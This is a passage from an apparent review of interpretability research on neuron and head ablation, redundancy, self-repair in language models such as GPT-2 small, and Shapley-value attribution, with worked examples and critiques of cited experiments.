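Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting". The neurons' contributions are unequal but partly interchangeable. A similar pattern arises in the invented model without any interaction in the logits. The readout hardly changes until the right class has lost most of its lead, as with accuracy in Meyes and colleagues' experiment with pairs of neurons.

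The model can lose any one of the six neurons in the "an" group and still predict nearly the same words, so the group is a good example of redundancy in the predictions. This doesn't show whether the neurons are redundant in the stronger sense of the two rocks, where a second contribution adds almost nothing to the first. Measuring the change in logits for each combination of neurons would help to distinguish the two kinds of redundancy.

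Redundancy also varies between groups. Another group of seven neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. Removing one particular neuron from this group raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six could not replace it.

Both sets of results depend on the unusual conditions of the tests. Losing the copying neuron might do less damage if the other MLP neurons in those layers were intact, because some of them might also support copying. The researchers had also selected prompts on which the complete group preserved the prediction and removing the group changed it considerably. This selection partly explains why removing nothing from the group had a small effect and removing all of it had a large one, but it did not guarantee that losing a single neuron would have a small effect.

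### Effects too small to measure

A neuron may also have a real effect that is smaller than the errors in the experiment. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the four models in the reasoning study, Mishra ablated MLP neurons and measured the loss on the reasoning tokens. The median effect of ablating a single neuron was 0.000024. To estimate the smallest effect the experiment could detect, Mishra made a sham change about the size of a rounding error and found a floor of 0.0001. At least half of the single-neuron effects were therefore too small to detect.

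Mishra also split the data in half, scored the same neurons or groups on each half, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Reliable scores should rank them similarly on both halves.

| Neurons ablated together | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Mishra concludes that attribution to single neurons is "numerically ill-posed at this scale" and recommends scoring groups of at least about 100 neurons. The results are good evidence that the single-neuron rankings in this experiment were unreliable. But calling the problem ill-posed goes too far, because ablating a neuron on a fixed set of texts has a definite effect on the loss. The smallest detectable effect depends on the experiment.

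One limit is numerical precision. Mishra ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008, compared with about 1.0000001 in the ordinary 32-bit format. Running the same ablations in 32-bit arithmetic should greatly reduce the rounding errors but would use more memory and computing time.

Averaging over more text can also help. If the errors on different tokens are independent, the error in their average falls with the square root of the number of tokens. Reducing a floor of 0.0001 to 0.000024 would take about 17 times as many tokens, and measuring the median neuron's effect with any accuracy would take even more. Averaging would help less if the rounding errors tended to be in the same direction.

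The low agreement between halves may also reflect the choice of problems. If a neuron matters only for problems about percentages, and most of those fall in one half of the data, the neuron will rank high in that half and low in the other, even with perfect arithmetic. A larger sample would make the halves more alike.

We also can't learn much about the most important neurons from the median. The model has 250,880 MLP neurons, so more than 125,000 could have negligible effects while a few hundred have effects that are easy to measure. The copying neuron in Llama-3.1-8B had a very large effect by itself, at least under the conditions of that test.

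### Opposite signs for neurons and groups

Mishra then ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's joint effect on the loss with the sum of its single-neuron effects. The single effects summed to a decrease in loss for all 50 groups, but joint ablation raised the loss for 45 of them. The joint effect was also typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons, but cancellation alone cannot reverse the sign. If ablating one neuron raises the loss by 3 and ablating another lowers it by 2, ablating both raises it by 1 unless the neurons interact. This sum of the single effects already includes the cancellation, so a different joint effect means either that the neurons interact or that some of the measurements are wrong.

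An interaction is plausible. Removing any one of 100 neurons might make no difference or even help slightly, while removing all of them takes away something the model needs. But measurement error is also plausible, because the typical single effect was below the floor. If every single-neuron measurement were too low by 0.00002, the sum of 100 would be too low by 0.002, while the joint measurement would include the error only once. Independent random errors would make about half the sums positive, so a shared error fits 50 negative sums better.

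The neuron scoring method may have added to the problem. Mishra names attribution patching as the neuron estimator and reports that it failed a validation test, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with true ablation effects. Any single effects estimated this way would leave out the curvature of the loss, which could matter a great deal for effects this small. Repeating the comparison with exact ablations in 32-bit arithmetic would show whether the opposite signs remain.

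Effects too small to measure individually can still be important together. If all 250,880 neurons had the median effect, with the same sign and no interactions, ablating them all would raise the loss by about 6. A researcher who finds no measurable effect should therefore report how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

### Wider networks

One reason for redundancy is that networks often have more neurons than they need. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times that size. The wider networks were at least as accurate as the narrower ones, and the researchers looked for two kinds of spare unit:

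- Removable units are those that a researcher can ablate without much change to the output. Casper and colleagues estimated their number by ablating random units until 20 percent of the predicted labels had changed.
- Repeated units have activations that a weighted sum of other units in the same layer can reproduce. The researchers counted how many units a layer could do without while still keeping 95 percent of the variation in its activations.

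With two exceptions, doubling a network's width more than doubled the number of each kind on average. The number of other units also grew, but more slowly. Ablating a random neuron is therefore more likely to have little effect in a wide network.

Two neurons with identical activity can both have very large ablation effects. Suppose both always have an activation of 1, and the output is 51 times the first minus 49 times the second. The output is 2, which a single neuron with a weight of 2 could produce. But ablating the first neuron changes the output to −49, and ablating the second changes it to 51. To remove the first neuron without changing the output, a researcher would also have to change the second neuron's weight to 2.

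Conversely, a neuron can be removable without duplicating another neuron. If its activity is unique but its outgoing weights are all zero, ablating it doesn't change the network's output.

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found that when the last hidden layer of a convolutional network was wide enough, its neurons tended to split into groups whose members carried the same information, apart from independent noise. Making the layer wider increased the number of groups. If ten such neurons contribute equally to an output, ablating one removes only a tenth of their combined contribution. Averaging over several neurons in a group also reduces the noise, which may be one reason extra neurons can improve performance on new data.

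However, redundancy does not guarantee good performance on new data. Casper and colleagues also found growing numbers of spare units in networks that had memorised random labels.

### Dropout and other training choices

Casper and colleagues found spare units even in networks trained without dropout or either of two other common methods for preventing overfitting. Each of these methods had only a modest effect on how the number of spare units grew with width. Dropout may still contribute to redundancy, since it gave Morcos and colleagues' networks some protection against ablation.

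Doimo and colleagues, by contrast, found their groups of redundant neurons only in networks trained with some such method, and only once those networks made no errors on their training data. The two results are compatible because a neuron can be removable, or reproducible from a combination of other neurons, without belonging to a group that carries identical information.

Casper and colleagues also found that changing the spread of a network's random starting weights tended to produce more removable units and fewer repeated ones, or the reverse. Two networks with the same design and similar accuracy can therefore respond differently to ablation.

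### The learning rule

In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues showed that the learning rule can change how many neurons a network uses for the same calculation. They trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 31, like adding hours on a 31-hour clock. These networks grok, meaning they fit their training examples long before they can solve new ones.

The researchers estimated how many of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were in use from the size of each neuron's outgoing weights, w:

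effective number of neurons = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

The result is 256 if all the neurons have equally large weights and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero weights. With a standard learning rule, the effective number was about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradients during training so that every neuron in the layer received an equally strong learning signal, which raised the effective number to about 254. Both kinds of network added numbers by representing them as angles and adding the angles. Their accuracy on new examples was 99.8 and 97.6 percent.

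The difference comes largely from weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. A strong learning signal can offset this shrinkage, but a neuron with a weak signal gradually fades. When the researchers left the gradients unchanged and adjusted each neuron's weight decay to match its signal, they got the same distributed solution. Training with dropout also spread the calculation over more neurons.

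They compared how the two solutions responded to the loss of neurons and how quickly they could learn subtraction.

| | Concentrated solution | Distributed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons lost before accuracy falls below 50%, removing the most harmful first | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable with accuracy still above 90%, smallest outgoing weights first | 62% | 20% |
| Training epochs needed to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |

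The distributed network depends less on its most important neurons, but it also has fewer neurons it can lose without harm. The number of neurons whose removal has a noticeable effect therefore depends on how the network learned the task as well as on the task itself. After a concentrated network had learned to add, Sager and colleagues switched it to the rescaled gradients, and its calculation spread across nearly all the neurons while accuracy stayed above 98 percent.

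In a separate comparison, removing the nearly unused neurons from the concentrated network did not change its accuracy on addition, but it increased the time needed to learn subtraction from 652 to 1,204 epochs. A neuron can therefore be unimportant for what a network does now and still help it learn something new.

Sager and colleagues found that the learning rule had a similar effect in a language model with 30 million parameters. With the kind of weight decay used in the addition networks, 24 percent of the model's MLP neurons were nearly unused. Balancing the weight decay for each neuron reduced this to 1.3 percent and slightly improved the model's predictions. With AdamW, a common optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, 0.9 percent were nearly unused.

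## Does the rest of the network compensate after an ablation?

A network can keep most of its output after losing a unit because other units were already supporting that output. This redundancy requires no change in the other units. In self-repair, later units change their activations in response to the missing signal, which partly restores the output within the same forward pass. Networks can also recover through retraining, as VGG-19 did after one epoch, but retraining changes the weights, while redundancy and self-repair do not.

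A researcher can distinguish redundancy from self-repair by recording the other units' activations before and after the ablation. Layer order also helps, as it did with the six neurons in the "an" group, because an ablation cannot affect other units in the same layer or in earlier ones.

### Preemption

In the earlier example of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks that hit the bottle at the same time. Suppose instead that Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't. Suzy throws, so Billy doesn't, and her rock breaks the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption. Suzy's throw clearly caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her throw.

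Self-repair has the same structure, with the ablated unit corresponding to Suzy and a later unit to Billy. Ablating the first unit changes the output very little because the later unit compensates, even though the first unit was producing the output in the intact network.

David Lewis dealt with cases like this by looking for a chain of dependence. Once Suzy's rock is in the air and Billy has put his down, whether the bottle breaks depends on her rock, and the rock's flight depends on her throw. Several later theories hold the backup fixed at what it actually did. If Billy doesn't throw whether or not Suzy does, the bottle breaks only if she throws. A researcher can do the same in a network by ablating one unit while holding the later units at their original activations.

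### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first known case of self-repair in a language model came from the two-name task that several earlier experiments used. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts the final name in a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. They call the task indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

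GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues explained most of its behaviour on this task with 26 heads. The main ones work in sequence:

- Duplicate token heads signal that "John" has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads use that signal to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

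The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer. To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

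When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name mover heads, other heads began to copy the right name to the output. They call these other heads backup name movers because the heads don't normally have this role. The ablation replaced each name mover's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name was needed but removed the information about which name it should be.

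Wang and colleagues considered the backup heads the most surprising redundancy they found. These heads make it harder to give a complete account of the task, because the components that matter depend on which others the researcher has ablated.

### Direct and total effects

One way to measure self-repair is to compare two effects of the same ablation:

- The total effect is the change in the readout when later units are free to respond. This is the single-unit effect used so far.
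- The direct effect is the change when all later units stay at their original activations.

In a transformer, the direct effect is easy to calculate because each component adds its output to the residual stream. A researcher can pass one head's output through the final step to the logits, keeping the final normalisation at its original value. The difference between the two effects measures self-repair:

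repair = direct effect − total effect.

If a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 1, the later units have made up for the other 2.

This difference is a net amount. Suppose one later unit adds 2 more in response to the ablation, while another, which relied on the ablated head's signal, adds 1 less. The measured repair is then 1. A negative value means the later units made the loss worse.

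A positive value also doesn't show that the network has a backup. In both cases below, A is the ablated head and B is a later unit.

| | A | B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B is a backup, A ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B opposes A, intact | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| B opposes A, A ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases the direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 1, so the measured repair is 2. But in the second case B has only stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there, which is the cancellation described in the previous section. Much of the later research on self-repair is about how often components like B act as backups and how often they oppose the signal.

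### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They prompted the model for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output at the last token with its output on another prompt, and they repeated this with 15 other prompts. The readout was the logit of the model's most likely answer minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

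They expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since ablating the layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. Instead, the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so which layers appeared important depended on the measure used.

To find the source of the difference, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer and remeasured the direct contribution of every later layer. In their examples, ablating an earlier attention layer, such as layer 18, considerably increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though they note that the name is not quite accurate because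 the compensation is only partial.

Several late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the most likely answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. They therefore resembled the opponent in the table above, while the attention layer resembled the backup.

Dropout would be an obvious explanation for backups, but this model had been trained without it.

### Opposition and rescaling

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) traced part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small to the two negative name movers. One of them, head 10.7, lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers are already predicting if that word has appeared in the text. When the three name movers are ablated, a weaker prediction of "Mary" reaches this head, so the head suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution before and after this ablation and found that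 the two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair.

Other heads had no large negative effect in the intact model but began to contribute after the ablation, so reduced opposition didn't appear to explain all of the repair. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers normally affect how much these later heads attend to each name, so removing the name movers changes what the later heads copy.

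In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair in ordinary text instead of specially written prompts. They ablated individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens of its training text. For each head, they averaged the self-repair over the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, because elsewhere they might mostly have measured noise. When they ablated heads in later layers, the rest of the network often compensated, though imperfectly. They also found self-repair in models of different sizes and families.

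Researchers have traced part of the measured compensation to LayerNorm, the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before the model calculates the logits. Suppose a head contributes 4 to a logit before LayerNorm, everything else contributes 6, and LayerNorm divides the total by 2. The logit is 5, and the head's direct effect is 4/2 = 2. Ablating the head makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm might now divide by only 1.8. The new logit is 6/1.8 = 3.33, a drop of 1.67 rather than 2. The difference of 0.33 is counted as compensation, although no other component has changed its output.

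Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to a few late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head. When they ablated the head, these neurons opposed the answer less. This resembles the change in the Chinchilla model's late MLP layers, but at the level of single neurons. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Looking for units that become important

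Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, re-examined the three name movers in GPT-2 small. On their prompts, the right name's logit was 2.57 higher than the wrong one's. Setting the outputs of all three to zero lowered this margin by only 0.28. The table shows how much the attention heads contributed directly to the margin before and after the ablation.

| | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
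|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The MLP layers and other parts of the model contribute the rest of the margin.)

The direct effect of the name movers was 2.52 and their total effect was 0.28, so the rest of the model made up for 89 percent of their contribution. The eight known backups account for about half of the recovery. The other heads changed from lowering the margin to raising it. Some of that change probably comes from the two negative name movers, as McDougall and colleagues' results would suggest.

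Gong and colleagues also ablated the eight backups, which lowered the margin by 0.30, about as much as removing the three name movers. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups, meaning the amount by which this drop exceeds the sum of the two separate drops, is 0.72. About half of the original margin still remained, so other heads also support the answer.

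Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for backups by ablating every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed. Each head's score is

growth = size of its effect without the name movers − size of its effect in the intact model.

For example, a head with an effect of 0.02 in the intact model and 0.09 without the name movers has a score of 0.07. A head with an effect of 0.50 in both cases has a score of zero.

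Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect by the variance of the changes in every word's logit, giving more weight to words that had a higher probability in the intact model. They then average over prompts. For small effects, the result is about twice the KL divergence. The method doesn't require the right answer. With 141 candidate heads, it takes 283 runs per prompt in addition to the original one.

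The table shows how well several scores ranked the eight known backup heads above the other 133 heads. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Name movers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of ablation effect | Present | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Present | 0.650 |
| AtP*, with corrections for cancellation | Present | 0.665 |
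| Size of ablation effect | Removed | 0.758 |
| Growth | Both | 0.941 |

Growth was clearly the best of these scores, though only four of the eight backups were among its eight highest-ranked heads. The result didn't depend on using zero as the replacement value. With means, values from other inputs or random values, the AUC was between 0.961 and 0.974. The difference between the AtP* scores with and without the name movers also worked well, with an AUC of 0.938. So most of the improvement comes from comparing the network in those two states.

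The test somewhat favours growth, since Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. To avoid this circularity, Gong and colleagues made a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the intact model's answer. They found five, three of them known backups. Ranking heads by growth gave an AUC of 0.983 for these five, compared with 0.444 for single ablation in the intact model.

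Removing other heads did not reveal the backups. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. When they removed one of these sets instead of the name movers, growth ranked the known backups with an average AUC of only 0.40. Rescaling also didn't explain why growth identified the backups after the name movers were removed, because holding the normalisation fixed raised that AUC from 0.941 to 0.983.

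### Holding the backups still

A head can become more active after an ablation without helping to preserve the answer. To test whether the backups helped, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the eight known backups at their outputs from before the ablation. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response to the ablation had been preserving part of it.

At least two of the eight backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7, can't have changed their outputs in response to the ablation, because they are in the same layer as two of the name movers and in an earlier layer than the third. They can still become more important, because later heads and the normalisation may treat the same outputs differently. But these two heads are redundant in the original sense, so the model's full set of backups combines redundancy with self-repair.

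Holding the eight heads with the highest growth at their original outputs lowered the margin by 0.90. Holding random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a large spread. But holding the eight heads whose activity was most closely correlated with that of the name movers lowered it by 1.97, so this test doesn't show that growth is the best way to choose the heads.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues measured how much repair each head carried in 12 further tests, covering four kinds of head in GPT-2 small. Growth was positively correlated with repair in 11 of them, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, they also removed four heads that continue repeated text, and then the ten heads with the highest growth. Removing those ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in every model. On average, removing the heads chosen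 by growth did 6.70 times as much damage as removing random heads, and removing those chosen by AtP* did 6.86 times as much, so growth did not have the large advantage it had in GPT-2 small.

### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some scores can't find a backup however accurately a researcher measures them. A small example is enough. Let

output = q + (1 − q) × b.

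Here q is 1 when the main unit is present and 0 when a researcher has removed it. Unit b is a backup, and unit n is irrelevant because it doesn't appear in the formula. Both b and n have an activation of 1.

| | Main unit present | Main unit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Output with b ablated | 1 | 0 |
| Output with n ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for b | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient for n | 0 | 0 |

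In the intact model, b and n have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score that uses only these three numbers for each unit must rank them equally. Removing the main unit shows that b can support the whole output, while n can support none of it.

The proof doesn't rule out finding b in the intact model by other means, such as looking at the weights or at how b's activation varies with the main unit's. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how closely their activity correlated with the name movers' activity found the known backups with an AUC of 0.93, almost as high as the AUC for growth. The proof also assumes that the backup is completely dormant, but the eight known backups together contributed 0.57 to the intact model's margin.

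### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the units that seem to compensate during self-repair were already opposing the ablated unit, and that the ablation releases their opposition rather than switching on a backup.

Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were asked whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted, and each model had judged both correctly. The measure was the correct verdict's logit minus the incorrect one's, summed over the two statements in each pair.

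In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two "core" neurons that strongly supported the right verdict on both kinds of statement. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from the other statement in the pair.

| Model | Core neurons | Margin before | Margin after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
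| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

The swap doesn't have to be complete. Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the paired statement, and m the midpoint between them. Ahmad and colleagues express any replacement value v as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and a dose of −1 is a complete swap.

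Ordinary ablations fit on the same scale, but their doses vary between inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on one statement and 1 on the other, and its average over the dataset is 2. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −1.67, which is more than a complete swap, while mean ablation gives −0.33. For a second pair with activations of 4 and 3, zero ablation gives −7 and mean ablation gives −3. Two researchers who both report removing the neuron may therefore have changed its signal by very different amounts.

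Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other units supported the right verdict at each dose. They set the core neurons to that dose, swapped one downstream unit's activation for its value on the paired statement, and recorded how much the margin fell. They propose that this effect, E, follows a straight line:

E = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how strongly the unit's effect depends on the core neurons' signal, and "own" is the unit's effect at a dose of 0. A unit with a negative slope is called a counterweight because its effect rises as the core neurons' signal is removed. A unit with a positive slope is called a relay because it passes the signal on.

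One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma is a clear counterweight. Its effect on the margin was −2.1 in the intact model, so it pushed against the right verdict. After a complete swap of the core neurons, its effect was +1.1. A straight line between these points gives an "own" value of about −0.5 and a slope of about −1.6. Someone who compared only the neuron's effects before and after ablating the core would see it change from harmful to helpful, and might conclude that it had taken over the core's function.

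### How good is the evidence for a fixed slope?

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream units and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the effects at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was within 9 percent of the range of a unit's response.

The size of the slopes was also related to the models' weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the pattern a core neuron writes to the residual stream matched the pattern each downstream unit reads from it. The rank correlation between this match and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This supports the idea that the coupling exists before any ablation. However, the match didn't predict the slope's sign, and it correlated about as strongly with the unit's effect in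 the intact model as with the size of the slope.

Rescaling by the normalisation step explained at most 4.5 percent of the changes checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's results, since they removed whole heads from different models, and swapping a neuron's activation for another natural value doesn't necessarily make the residual stream smaller.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the names task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit are in later layers, where they can respond. Seven of them followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads had slopes too close to zero to distinguish from no response. The third, 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight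 when the researchers included head 10.7 in the core.

The evidence has several limits. Apart from the names task, all the results come from one kind of question, with the verdict measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the downstream units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other units. The straight line applies only between doses of 1 and −1. Beyond a complete swap the responses level off, and zero-ablating a neuron can easily fall in that range. Because the test doses lie between the fitted ones, they show that the response is smooth but don't exclude other smooth curves.

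### Dormant backups or standing opposition?

The two accounts use different terms but can describe the same unit. In Gong and colleagues' small example, ablating unit b has an effect of 1 − q, where q is the strength of the main unit. The effect is 0 in the intact model, where q is 1, and rises to 0.25 when q is 0.75 and to 0.5 when q is 0.5. Unit b is therefore a dormant backup, since ablating it has no effect in the intact model, and also a counterweight in Ahmad and colleagues' terms, since its effect follows a straight line with a fixed negative slope.

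Both groups also measure interactions. The growth score compares a head's effect with and without the name movers, while γ measures how fast the effect changes between two such points. If the response is linear and both measurements use the same readout and the same intervention on the head, either one predicts the other once the size of the dose is known.

Gong and colleagues' own data fit a gradual response. They weakened the three name movers in steps and measured how much the margin fell on average when they also ablated one of the known backups.

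| Name movers' output removed | Effect of ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The effect rises by 0.014 or 0.015 at each step. This looks much more like a steady increase than a response that starts only when the name movers fail completely.

The accounts conflict over whether some units stay unresponsive until most of the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues write that their results don't rule out units that have almost no coupling in the intact model and act only after an ablation. They add that such a unit would count against their explanation.

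Gong and colleagues use head 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of only −0.012 for the same head, which was not reliably different from zero. The head may respond only to a large loss. The results may also differ because Ahmad and colleagues changed two name movers instead of three, and measured the head's total effect instead of its direct contribution. A later head could reduce that total effect by cancelling part of what 10.6 adds.

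A decisive experiment would weaken all three name movers in small steps and measure both the direct and the total effect of head 10.6 at each step. If the head responds in proportion to the weakening, its effect should begin to change at the smallest steps, and a line fitted to those steps should roughly predict its effect when the name movers are removed completely. If the head responds only past a threshold, its effect should stay flat and then rise sharply.

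The researcher would have to examine each prompt separately, because averaging can turn several switches into a straight line. Suppose a head's effect jumps from 0 to 0.4 at a different point on each of four prompts:

| Signal removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Prompt 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
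| Average | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The average rises steadily even though the head never responds gradually. Gong and colleagues' figures are averages over prompts and heads, and Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of pairs. Their nearly straight lines are therefore good evidence about average behaviour but weaker evidence about how a unit responds to one input.

The answer would affect how researchers search for compensating units. If the slopes already exist in the intact model, researchers could find these units by altering the core slightly and seeing which effects change. If some units are switches, small alterations won't reveal them, and researchers will have to remove the core completely.

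### Do single neurons have backups?

Most of this evidence comes from ablating components much larger than a neuron. Wang et al., McDougall et al. and Gong et al. ablated attention heads, and McGrath et al. ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda also ablated heads, though some of the units that responded were single neurons.

Ahmad and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about neurons. They changed one or two core neurons at a time. Of their 81 downstream units, 54 were MLP neurons, and 49 of those had a reliable slope. This shows that neurons can respond when another neuron's signal is lost. But the core neurons were exceptional, because they accounted for more than half of the model's margin on the task. An ordinary neuron has a much smaller effect on the residual stream, so later units may have little to respond to.

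A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a particular neuron has a backup. A researcher can check by calculating the neuron's direct effect. If that is also small, later units have little direct contribution to replace, although the neuron may still matter through its effects on them. If the direct effect is large, the researcher can ablate the neuron again while holding groups of later units at their original activations, which shows where the compensation comes from. Weakening the neuron in steps can help show whether those units were already opposing it or began to respond only after it was greatly weakened.

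## Can scores over many joint removals tell redundant units from idle ones?

A redundant unit and an idle unit can both have no effect when ablated alone. The difference appears only when other units are missing too, and there are far too many combinations of units to test them all. A researcher can instead sample combinations and average each unit's effect over them. The best-known score of this kind is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members.

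### The Shapley value

Suppose a researcher ablates every unit and then restores them one at a time in some order. Each unit gets credit for the change in output when it returns, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)].

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n units. S is the set of units restored before unit i, and V(S) is the readout when only the units in S are intact.

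The table gives two examples, each with units a and b and an idle unit c. In the first function, either a or b alone raises the output from 0 to 1, while in the second, both must be present.

| Order of restoration | Credit if either is enough | Credit if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | b |
| a, c, b | a | b |
| c, a, b | a | b |
| b, a, c | b | a |
| b, c, a | b | a |
| c, b, a | b | a |

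In both functions, a and b each get the credit in three of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/2. Unit c never gets any credit, so its value is 0. The Shapley value therefore separates redundant units from idle ones here, but it can't separate redundant units from units that are both necessary.

With two interacting units, each unit's Shapley value averages the effect of removing it from the full network and the effect of restoring it when both units are removed. These effects are 0 and 1 for a redundant unit, and 1 and 0 for a jointly necessary unit, so both kinds of unit get the same score of 1/2.

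Redundancy also lowers each unit's score. If any one of 1,000 units can produce the full output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.001. Another unit that independently adds 0.01 would score ten times as high as any of them, although removing all 1,000 would reduce the output 100 times as much as removing that one.

A unit can score zero even when it matters. To show that the Shapley formula accounts for interactions, Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, describe two neurons that improve performance when both are present or both are absent, and harm it when only one is present. Suppose performance is 1 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. Restoring the first neuron lowers performance by 1, and restoring the second raises it by 1. Each neuron is equally likely to be restored first, so its average credit is 0. Ordinary ablation would detect both neurons, because removing either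 one from the full network lowers performance from 1 to 0.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves a similar result for input features. A feature relevant to a prediction can have a Shapley value of zero, while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. A score of zero is therefore good evidence that a unit is idle only if its contributions don't change sign from one set to another.

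### Neuron Shapley

Neuroscientists used this idea on networks before it reached large image classifiers. In 2004, Keinan and colleagues proposed multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, which uses experiments that damage several parts of a brain or artificial network at once to estimate how much each part contributes. Fakhar and Hilgetag's *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) applied the method to a small network that played an arcade game and found that damaging one part at a time gave biased results. A later application to the language model Mixtral-8x7B identified experts that specialise in particular languages.

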